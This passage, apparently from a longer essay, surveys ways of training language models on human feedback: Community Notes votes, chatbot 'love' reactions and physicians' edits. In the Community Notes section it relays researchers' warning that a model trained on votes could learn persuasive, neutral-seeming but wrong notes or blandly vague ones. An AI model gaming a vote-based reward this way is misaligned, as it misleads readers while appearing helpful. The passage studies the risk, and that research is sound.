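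*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed turning such predictions into a reward. A reward model would predict the votes of many kinds of rater, the scoring formula would turn those votes into an expected i_n, and training would increase it. Li, De and colleagues called this reinforcement learning from community feedback, a name Tong and colleagues also use for their work with citations.

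Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, also warned that a model could learn to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong, or settle into a bland style that offends no one. The second risk follows from the formula, because a note's i_n falls if either side dislikes it. A blunt sentence about liver damage might score below a vague one about "possible side effects".

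X now uses a version of this training in Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the team that runs the programme. It includes a Grok model trained on Community Notes data to research and write notes, and another trained to predict whether people will find a note helpful. In June 2026 people still decided which notes appeared, but the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

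These figures show that people accept the system's notes, but not how much the training on votes contributed. Its notes can also come from a general-purpose Grok model with a detailed prompt, and much of its efficiency comes from filtering drafts and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes by a different language-model writer with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the model's notes scored significantly higher. Both studies measure success by votes, so neither rules out the persuasive but inaccurate notes that Li and colleagues worried about.

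Miller and colleagues also trained a model to predict which posts will receive a helpful note, so that the system can skip the rest. A note needs about ten ratings to qualify, and a note on a post that few people see is unlikely to get them. The model's training labels therefore depend on whether enough people rated the note as well as on whether the post was misleading. As a result, the model learns to skip posts with few viewers, even if those viewers badly need the context.

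Reactions to a chatbot's answers give even less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on the "love" reactions that people left on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Every message without a reaction counted as a negative example, although most people never react to anything. A patient is unlikely to leave a "love" reaction on a message about a liver injury, even if she needed to know about it. The researchers combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety.

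### What an edit shows

An edit gives more information than a vote because it shows what someone changed. Suppose a physician edits a draft summary of the heart-drug trial before giving it to a patient. She replaces "hepatotoxicity" with "liver damage", deletes the number of hospitals and uses the space to say that yellowing skin is a reason to call the doctor. Because the summary is limited to 150 words, the last two changes show that she considers the warning more important than the number of hospitals. The first suggests that she doesn't expect her patient to know the technical word. She also has more reason to read carefully than a paid rater does, because she will use the summary.

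In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn such changes into a written description of what the user wants. Their method, CIPHER, adds this description to the prompt for later drafts. For the physician, it might be "plain words, with warning signs the patient can act on". She can read and correct this description, which she couldn't do with a reward model's internal numbers. Gao and colleagues knew the true preferences, and the descriptions were significantly similar to them.

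Fan and colleagues compared their own system with CIPHER, which scored only 0.524 on the quantum researchers' choices. But they gave CIPHER comparisons instead of edits, so the result shows little about how well it learns from edits.

Developers can also train a model on edits directly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes two ways. The first treats the edited text as a demonstration to imitate, which works well if the text is good, but a user's edits may still leave it far from the best answer. The second treats the edit as a comparison and trains the model to prefer the edited text to the draft. This is safer when the edit is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much more the text should change. For example, the physician's added sentence about yellowing skin improved the summary, but adding three more sentences might make it worse.

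An edit, like a choice between two summaries, doesn't show why someone made it. The physician may have replaced "hepatotoxicity" because her patient wouldn't understand it, because it might frighten him, or because she dislikes long words. Only the first reason implies that the term should stay in a summary for a cardiologist. Unless the system records who each summary was for, a physician who replaces a technical term for a patient and restores it for a cardiologist will seem to have changed her mind.

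The parts she left alone are even harder to interpret. If she edits only when the improvement is worth the effort to her, an unchanged sentence may be good, or it may have a fault she didn't think was worth fixing. She may also not have read it. Like a rater who hasn't read the trial report, she can't correct an omission she doesn't know about.
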